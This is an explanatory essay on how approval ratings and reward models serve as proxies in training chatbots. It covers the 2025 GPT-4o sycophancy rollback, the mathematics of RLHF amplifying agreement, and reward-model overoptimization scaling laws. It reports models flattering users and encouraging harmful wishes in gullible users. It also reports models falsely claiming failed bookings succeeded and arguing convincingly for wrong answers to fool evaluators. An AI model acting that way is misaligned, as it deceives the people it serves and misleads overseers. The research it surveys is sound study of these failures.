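Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, notes that "addictive design" still has no precise definition. She argues that it describes a whole service built to maximise engagement, including its data and algorithms as well as features such as autoplay. Switching off autoplay would therefore not be a full remedy, since a site could still rank everything by predicted clicks. In November 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that the recommender system behind TikTok's "For You" feed breaches the Digital Services Act through a "rabbit hole effect".

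## Users' approval as a stand-in for helping them

Most chatbots let users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. A thumbs-up is better evidence than a click that the answer helped, because the user has read the answer and liked it. But users usually press the button before acting on the answer, and people tend to like hearing that they are right. A chatbot trained to earn approval may therefore become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

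### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) says 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

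OpenAI scores a model's answers with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A new reward can do this even if the old one stays the same. Suppose the primary reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. With 80 per cent of the weight on the primary reward, the honest answer wins by 0.90 to 0.66. With 40 per cent, the flattering answer wins by 0.78 to 0.70. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.)

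Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, and the results were generally good. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the test results, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

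The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and it had just trained the model partly on thumbs ratings. A good result could therefore mean that training had raised users' approval without making the model more helpful. The expert testers' judgments were the closest OpenAI had to a measure that was not used in training.

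By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In a second account, on 2 May, it listed several changes that may have contributed, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and called this an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI doesn't describe any experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem came from the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

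The update was also meant to improve ChatGPT's default personality, which may have contributed to the sycophancy. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models, including GPT-4o, on real conversations with the answers rewritten in a warmer style. The models' error rate rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics mostly held steady. This training used no approval ratings, so a friendlier style can increase sycophancy even without them.

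OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and base more of its feedback on long-term satisfaction.

### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on people's preferences makes a model more sycophantic. They start with an idealised form of training that raises the reward but charges a penalty for moving away from the original model's answers. The penalty depends on the KL distance, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved. The result of this training has an exact formula:

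new share of an answer = old share × e^(βr) / Z

Here r is the answer's reward, and β is the optimisation pressure, which is higher when the penalty is lower. Z is the number that makes the new shares add up to 100 per cent.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it in 30 of 100 answers and corrects it in the other 70. Agreement gets a reward of 1 and correction gets 0. At β = 1, each agreeing answer has a weight of e, or about 2.72, and each correction has a weight of 1. The totals are 81.5 for agreement and 70 for correction, so the trained model agrees 54 per cent of the time. At β = 2, each agreeing answer has a weight of about 7.39, and the model agrees 76 per cent of the time.

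The general result uses a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Then

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the original model's answers. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when agreeing answers have higher weights, on average, than corrections. If p is the original rate of agreement, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of agreeing and correcting answers, the change equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z. In the example at β = 1, this is 0.3 × 0.7 × 1.72 / 1.52, or about 24 percentage points.

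Because of the factor p(1 − p), training shifts a model less if it almost never agrees with a false belief. If the model starts out agreeing 1 per cent of the time, the same rewards raise that to only 2.7 per cent at β = 1 and 6.9 per cent at β = 2.

A developer can't always predict the effect of strong training from the average rewards. In the invented case in the table's last column, every correction earns 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0, but the tenth earns 3 because it is very charming.

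| Pressure (β) | Agreement earns 1, correction 0 | Agreement earns 0, correction 1 | A few agreeing answers earn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| 1 | 54% | 14% | 31% |
| 2 | 76% | 5% | 71% |

In the last column, corrections have a higher average reward than agreement (1 against 0.3), so light training reduces agreement. Stronger training favours the few answers with exceptionally high scores, so agreement more than doubles. Strong selection favoured the rarest answer in the three-answer example in much the same way.

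A reward model that learns from people's comparisons, as the backflip robot's did, scores an agreeing answer one point higher than a correction if people choose the agreeing answer 73 per cent of the time. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people may favour agreement because it seems more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. They conjecture, but don't test, that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as when a user presses a thumbs-up button.

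The researchers tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with the user. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions.

The researchers then drew several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers reduced sycophancy on most questions, where the reward models correctly scored agreement lower, but increased it on the rest, where they scored agreement higher. A model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

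The paper's proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief:

λ = (1/β) ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative.

In the first example, λ is 1, which cancels the reward for agreeing and leaves agreement at 30 per cent. This changes the trained model less than any other way of preventing an increase, but it doesn't remove the sycophancy that was there before training.

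Shapira and colleagues prove this mathematically but don't train a model with the penalty. They cite an earlier experiment in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when used to select among several answers. In practice, the developer needs a program that detects when a model agrees with a false belief. That program is another proxy, and training could exploit its mistakes. For example, a model might stop openly endorsing a false belief but leave out the facts against it.

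### Simulated users and a gullible 2 per cent

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what might happen if developers trained directly on users' ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is small by today's standards and already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers, on a 10-point scale according to a summary on the forum LessWrong (*On targeted manipulation and deception when optimizing LLMs*). After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model towards answers with especially good ratings and away from those with especially bad ones.

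| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Supporting a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
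| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user rewarded it. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would rate honest advice more highly, so the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. Descriptions of one group suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while those of the other suggested that they made their own decisions. Only the gullible users gave good ratings to harmful encouragement.

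Even when only 2 per cent of users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else suitable advice. This policy earns the highest reward because it gives each group what that group rates well. It is also hard to notice, since a developer who reads 100 conversations at random has a 13 per cent chance of seeing none that involve a gullible user.

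The researchers mixed general safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which would have falsely reassured a developer relying on them. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after the harmful training, and showed no difference from the original model when 2 per cent of users were gullible.

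The researchers also used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions of this filter they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model being trained from lying about failed bookings. That model instead learned to make users doubt whether they wanted to travel, which the filter was less likely to catch.

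The experiment's biggest weakness is that it had no real users. The researchers chose settings where they expected problems and told the simulated users what to like. The experiment shows what training can find if some people reward harmful answers, but not how many people do.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o episode has since provided evidence from a real product for the simpler part of the finding, that users' ratings can push a chatbot towards flattery and that ordinary tests can miss it. But OpenAI doesn't report that the model singled out vulnerable users, and the company attributed the problem to several changes.

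### People like advice that makes them less willing to apologise

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested whether people rate sycophantic advice highly when it may serve them badly. They first found that 11 language models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One comparison used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all chosen because the community had decided that the writer was at fault. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of them.

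The affirmation can be subtle. Stanford (2026) describes a user who asked whether it was wrong to have deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model called the behaviour unconventional but attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them in the wrong, and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, participants discussed a real dispute from their own lives with a chatbot. The table shows how the sycophantic reply changed average ratings on a seven-point scale, compared with the other reply.

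| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply presented as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real dispute | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Neither the style of the reply nor telling people it came from an AI significantly changed these effects. Participants also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more inclined to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues report in their 2025 preprint of the same title that participants rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality in both the live chat and the experiment on style. A developer comparing the two chatbots by user ratings would therefore have chosen the one that made people less willing to apologise.

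The imagined disputes provide clearer evidence of harm than the real ones, because in the live chats the researchers had only the participant's side of the story, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured what people intended to do shortly after reading or chatting, so they can't show whether anyone's relationship suffered.

### How much approval reveals

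In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers measure sycophancy, for example by asking a model "Are you sure?" and checking whether it abandons a correct answer. None of the studies measured how people perceive the behaviour. A model's general unreliability could be mistaken for sycophancy, as could an adaptation that a user finds useful. They recommend a more neutral term, such as "agreeableness bias", for evaluations without human participants.

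The experiments by Cheng and colleagues answer part of this criticism because they measured the effects on people, but they do not establish how often a good adviser should agree. The blog Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes a letter to *Science* by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, who calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of the reinforcement signals used in training. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the reply by Cheng and colleagues, accepts that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use a chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. The choice of baseline especially affects the Reddit comparison, because the researchers selected posts on which the human approval rate was zero.

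Some users also want affirmation. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 Reddit posts about ChatGPT from the second half of 2025, along with about 140,000 comments. Many users found ChatGPT's praise irritating or worried that it would encourage bad decisions. Others, particularly people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, valued it as emotional support. These users may also be at the greatest risk from a chatbot that never disagrees, so their approval doesn't show whether it helps them.

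The same discussions show that users can detect sycophancy. One person deliberately proposed bad business ideas to ChatGPT and found that it supported them all. Others compared its answers with those of other chatbots. In the Stanford experiments, by contrast, participants apparently rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic models as equally objective, since Stanford concluded that they couldn't tell the difference. These participants had only one short encounter with the model and no particular reason to test it.

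Approval can also be informative. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and it used user feedback to recognise the GPT-4o problem after launch. A preference for agreement may also be sensible, because users are often right.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) distinguished justified from unjustified agreement in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They examined 12,759 votes from Chatbot Arena, where people ask a question and vote for the better of two models' answers. The winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one in 28.4 per cent of cases, less agreeable in 19.8 per cent and equally agreeable in the rest. Voters therefore had only a weak preference for agreement overall, and the researchers found that it often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

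The pattern was stronger in the area that Cheng and colleagues studied. When the user made a false claim about morality or a relationship, the gap between the two percentages rose from 8.6 to 23.4 points. For correct factual claims, it was 14.2 points. In another dataset, built with annotators from five countries to study differences in values, the gap for false moral and interpersonal claims was −2.3 points. Users' votes may therefore be a fair guide to answers about facts but a poor one to advice about a quarrel.

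Even a weak preference can matter if training optimises for it strongly enough. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59 per cent of the Chatbot Arena votes, which corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.36. If agreement with a false belief had that lead, Shapira and colleagues' formula implies that training would raise the rate of such agreement from 30 to 47 per cent at β = 2, and to 72 per cent at β = 5. This is a rough illustration, because the votes covered true claims as well as false ones and an answer's reward depends on more than agreement. The Meta researchers examined the votes but didn't train a model on them.

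### Chatbots since the rollback

In the same study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages designed to elicit unjustified agreement. Another language model judged the answers, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers about 92 per cent of the time. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 to 47.88 per cent. Sycophancy on this kind of test is therefore avoidable, though still common in some models.

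The models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages from users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, compared with 14.0 per cent of messages from users who seemed open to it.

When the researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, whereas someone else's profile made little difference. The profiles and messages were artificial, so these figures don't show how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use. They do suggest that a model's memory of its user may contribute to sycophancy, as OpenAI suspected in 2025. The simulated therapist also relied on personal descriptions to identify gullible users.

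Making a model agree less doesn't satisfy everyone. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, point out that users complained when ChatGPT was too flattering and again when it became cold. They propose an optional mode in which the model acts as a coach that challenges the user, who can overrule its advice. Developers would judge this mode by later outcomes, such as whether the user regrets a decision or makes progress towards her goals.

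To learn whether advice about a quarrel had helped, a developer would have to ask the user weeks later, and preferably ask the other person as well. Return visits would be an easier long-term measure to collect, but flattery can raise them, just as it can raise thumbs-up ratings. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were more willing to return to the model that flattered them.

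## Raters' judgments and models trained to predict them

Developers can pay people to compare a model's answers, and give them instructions and training, instead of relying only on whichever users press a thumbs-up button. Paid raters usually judge answers to someone else's question, so flattery may sway them less than it sways users. But raters can't score every answer a model produces in training, so developers train a reward model to predict the raters' choices, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

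RLHF with paid raters uses two proxies. A rater's judgment stands in for the quality of an answer, and the reward model's score stands in for the rater's judgment. If a rater misses a bug in a program, a reward model that predicts her judgment perfectly will overrate the program too. If she would have caught the bug but was never given a similar program to rate, the reward model may still score the program highly.

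### How comparisons become a score

The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which a rater preferred one to the other. It follows the same rule as the backflip robot's reward predictor, called the Bradley–Terry model. If the preferred answer scores r₁ and the other r₂, training lowers a penalty of

ln(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

averaged over all the comparisons. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule gives to the rater's choice. If the preferred answer scores 1.2 and the other 0.2, the penalty is 0.31. If the scores were the other way round, it would be 1.31, so training would push the two scores towards the right order.

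Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The formula also doesn't distinguish between reasons for disagreement. A one-point lead could come from a single unsure rater who picks the first answer three times in four, or from a group in which three-quarters firmly prefer the first answer and a quarter firmly prefer the second. Training then favours the first answer in both cases.

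### KL distance and the penalty on it

Training against these scores changes how often the model gives each answer. KL distance measures the size of the change:

KL = Σ (new share) × ln(new share / old share)

The sum runs over every possible answer. Before training, the invented model agreed with a false belief 30 per cent of the time. If training raises this to 54 per cent, the distance is 0.54 × ln(0.54/0.30) + 0.46 × ln(0.46/0.70), or about 0.12. At 76 per cent, it is 0.45.

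Developers usually charge the model for moving. In the standard version, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* sets out, training raises

average reward − c × KL,

where a higher c keeps the model closer to its starting point. (In Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy, the pressure β is 1/c.) The raters compared answers that the original model, or one close to it, was likely to give, so the reward model's scores are most reliable for answers like those.

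If a developer instead draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the distance is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Keeping the better of two answers gives a distance of 0.19, and keeping the best of 100 gives 3.6.

### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes answers better or only more convincing. The models had about 7 billion parameters and are small and old by today's standards.

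In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Several people working without a time limit had already established the right option. In the other task, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, about 34 on average.

The researchers hired 35 experienced readers for the questions and 10 students who knew Python for the programs. The readers could consult the passage but had three minutes for each question. The students had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

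For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for those, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated the students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. Passing the two tests correlated more strongly with the students' verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

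| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators approved more answers after training, but the answers were correct only slightly more often. Guessing between two options gives an error rate of 50 per cent, so in the first row the evaluators ended up worse than chance. They were wrong about four times in ten even before training, which suggests that three minutes was too short to judge a long passage.

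The trained models invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs were harder to read, so the students had to rely more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests and the original model's passed 58.3 per cent, but only the trained model's program passed every test the student wrote.

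Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on true correctness. Those models did become more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

### What the models could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code and found serious faults in the question-answering task (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). During training, the program cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to find the right answer. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could only score arguments on whether they sounded good. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same option, always A or always B, about 98 per cent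 of the time.

They then repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as realistic, since human judges often don't see everything either. That is true of some raters, but the paper doesn't mention the shortened passages, and a developer would normally try to avoid them.

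The question-answering results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The programming results hold up somewhat better, but the code also truncated about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the answers. The length limit may have encouraged the dense programs that the students found hard to read. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and doubt only how much the experiment shows about the strength of that incentive.

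### A large reward model in place of the truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels. Precise curves would have required a very large number of human ratings, so they replaced the raters with a large reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and scored the results with the large one.

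The small model's score kept rising under pressure. The large model's score, which counted as the true score, rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL distance, these curves fit the true score:

- Choosing the best of n answers: d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: d(a − b·log d)

Here a is related to how fast the true score rises at first, and b to how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

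With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the first curve gives these results:

| d | KL distance | Answers to choose from (n) | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first six answers. Choosing from 150 answers adds a little more, but that extra gain is gone by 22,000. With 24 million answers to choose from, the selected answer is on average no better than one drawn at random.

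In general, this curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance. Halving b doubles both the distance to the peak and the score there. With a = 1 and b = 0.125, the peak is at d = 4, so the developer would have to choose among 24 million answers to reach it. Choosing among a few dozen answers with a good reward model is therefore fairly safe, at least in this set-up.

With natural logarithms, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, it peaks at d = 2.7 with a score of 1.36. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL distance than best-of-n selection to achieve the same improvement, so a KL distance that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

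The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000. This makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards to all the data. Larger reward models had smaller values of b. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL distance.

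### Why the true score falls

Random error in the reward model can't by itself explain the fall. Suppose the reward is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Selecting for high reward then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. The share of each extra point of reward that reflects real quality is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

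If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. The developer gets less than the reward promises, but more reward still means better answers on average. (This can fail if the noise is occasionally enormous.)

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers too long to be useful. The researchers had seen this in other experiments with the same set-up.

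The large reward model made these measurements possible because it could score any number of answers cheaply and consistently. But the experiment took its scores as correct by definition, so it can't show whether human raters are right. If human judgments had been taken as correct in the same way, the 2017 robot hand that fooled people into thinking it was grasping an object would have counted as a success. The large and small reward models also had the same architecture, so they may have shared mistakes that people wouldn't make, and the labels had none of the disagreement found among real raters. The gap could therefore be larger for a reward model trained on human ratings.

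### Whether the curves hold for newer models

Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on raters' comparisons, for example with direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fits these methods too, with about half the error of a quadratic curve. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent over-optimisation. The study used GPT-4's preferences between answers as its measure of true quality, and those preferences are also a proxy.

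*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the earlier design with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the labels, and the researchers used 600 to 300,000 comparisons to train reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They recorded the highest true score each reward model could reach by selecting among up to 8,192 answers.

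This peak rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so the gains from extra data soon became much smaller. On the fitted curve, half of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons comes by about 10,000. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in some settings and leads to much the same conclusion. The pattern also held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

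According to Aouad and colleagues' theory, the KL distance a developer can safely allow grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data would justify only about 2.3 more units of distance. They didn't refit the 2022 curves, and they leave tests with human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

Human ratings supply the truth in a study by Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*. They took summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, gradually gave more weight to the items a proxy scored highly, and tracked the average human rating. The gain was approximately

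A·√KL + B·KL.

With d for √KL, this becomes d(A + B·d), the best-of-n curve with B in place of −b. A depends on how closely the proxy follows human ratings overall, and B depends on the ratings of items with unusually high or low proxy scores. Estimates of A and B from 30 per cent of the items predicted the gain on the remaining items better than A alone did.

This supports the shape of the curve for people's ratings, but only under very light pressure. Choi and colleagues checked it up to a KL distance of 0.10, which is less than the 0.19 produced by keeping the better of two answers. They warn against using the curve to predict what happens at larger distances, and the text generator with three possible answers shows why. Its quality falls from 0.74 to 0.47 when the developer keeps the best of 100 answers, even though a curve with its values of A (about 0.19) and B (about −0.01) would show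 a long, steady improvement. The curve misses the fall because B barely reflects an answer that appears 2 per cent of the time.

Accuracy can also start falling much sooner than the 2022 curves suggest. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a model on legal questions, and it learned to avoid committing to an answer. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the reward rose while accuracy on held-out questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent. The KL distance was still only 0.007. The test had just 84 questions and the researchers reported three early checkpoints, so the results can't establish the shape of a curve. But they do support Gao and colleagues' warning that a small but well-aimed change can greatly alter a model's behaviour.

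The newer work is therefore good evidence for an early gain that shrinks as pressure increases. The evidence for the later fall still comes mostly from experiments in which one model judges another, and none of the three 2026 studies fits the full reinforcement-learning curve to a current model.

### Biases that remain in reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five publicly available reward models, including one at the top of a leading benchmark. To test for length bias, they collected three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a long correct answer. A sound reward model should prefer the short correct answer to the wrong one as often as it prefers the long correct answer to the wrong one.

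None of the five did. The oldest model did no better than chance when the answers were similar in length, but often picked the correct answer when it was the longer one. Several newer models sometimes made the opposite error, preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had chosen the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that they overcorrected.

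All five models also penalised uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. When two answers were equally wrong, the models tended to prefer the more confident one. A language model trained on such scores could learn to sound certain when it should express doubt. The five models also showed sycophancy and favoured answers in certain positions or in the style of particular language models.

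They reduced some of these biases without retraining the reward model. For length, they recorded the model's internal activity on long and short correct answers and subtracted one average from the other, which gave a direction in the model's internal space that roughly represents length. They then removed the part of each answer's activity that lay along this direction before the model calculated the score, and length affected the score less. The same method worked for uncertainty and position, but not for sycophancy or style, which a single direction doesn't capture well. The method also requires the developer to know which bias to look for.

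### Ensembles, AI graders and written rubrics

Another remedy is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and use their average or lowest score. If an answer exploits an error in only one of them, the others can lower its score. Aouad and colleagues cite several papers in which ensembles and similar cautious methods help. Ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking", according to the title of one of these papers, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023).

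The results from the five reward models suggest that an ensemble helps when its members make different mistakes. The old and new models made opposite mistakes about length, so averaging their scores would cancel part of the error. But if every model scores a confident wrong answer above a hesitant one, the ensemble will too, whether it uses the average or the lowest score. Reward models trained on the same ratings are especially likely to share mistakes that came from the raters.

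Developers can also replace the raters with an AI grader, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that the model being trained can learn to exploit the grader's blind spots and stylistic preferences.

A written rubric can make a grader's standards more explicit, but someone has to choose the criteria. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) derived a rubric from outcomes that a program had checked. They studied AI agents on tasks such as customer service, where an agent can write a polished confirmation of a booking that never went through. A language model repeatedly revised the rubric to make a grader's verdicts agree with the recorded outcomes, and the researchers then tested the final version on new attempts.

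The grader passed 17.3 per cent of failed attempts with a general rubric and 11.5 per cent with the derived one. The difference is only three attempts, and the two rubrics' overall agreement with the outcomes did not differ significantly. The researchers used the rubric to evaluate agents, not to train them, so the result doesn't show whether the rubric would remain hard to fool if an agent trained against it.

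### Stopping early and collecting new ratings

There is good evidence for part of the view that developers can manage overoptimisation by stopping training in time and continuing to collect ratings of the model's latest answers. The best-of-n curve is quite flat near its peak. In the worked example, choosing from anywhere between 25 and 1,400 answers gives at least 93 per cent of the highest possible score, so a developer doesn't need to find the exact peak. She still needs some new human ratings to find it approximately, because the reward model's score keeps rising after the true score starts to fall.

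A KL penalty can serve the same purpose as stopping training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, whatever the size of the penalty. The penalty made the model stop moving sooner but didn't help it find better answers at the same distance.

The best point to stop training may differ between models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained three sizes of the same language model without a penalty for moving away from the original model. The smallest and largest kept moving away without immediately collapsing, but the middle-sized one badly overoptimised at similar KL distances from the original. In the legal example, accuracy was already falling in the first tenth of training.

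New ratings address the cause more directly, because they correct the reward model on the kinds of answers the policy now gives. Without them, an agent playing Pong in the 2017 experiments sometimes learned to keep a volley going indefinitely. Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement-learning curve to k rounds of training, each with a newly trained reward model:

d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

This is equivalent to running the original curve k times over shorter distances and adding up the gains. Under the formula, the tenth round therefore improves the model as much as the first, which can't continue indefinitely. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short. New ratings also don't remove the ordinary noise in each reward model.

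Both remedies rely on raters to recognise a good answer. If raters approve wrong programs because the bugs are hard to find, collecting more of their ratings adds more of the same mistakes to the training data. Stopping training when their approval peaks doesn't help either, since approval can keep rising while correctness stays flat.

Developers can reduce these mistakes by giving raters more time, better tools and all the relevant information. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun, accuracy rose from near chance to 72 per cent when both the policy and the reward model received the full passages. To check the raters, developers need a smaller set of slower, more expert judgments that they keep out of training, like the untimed readings that established the right answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

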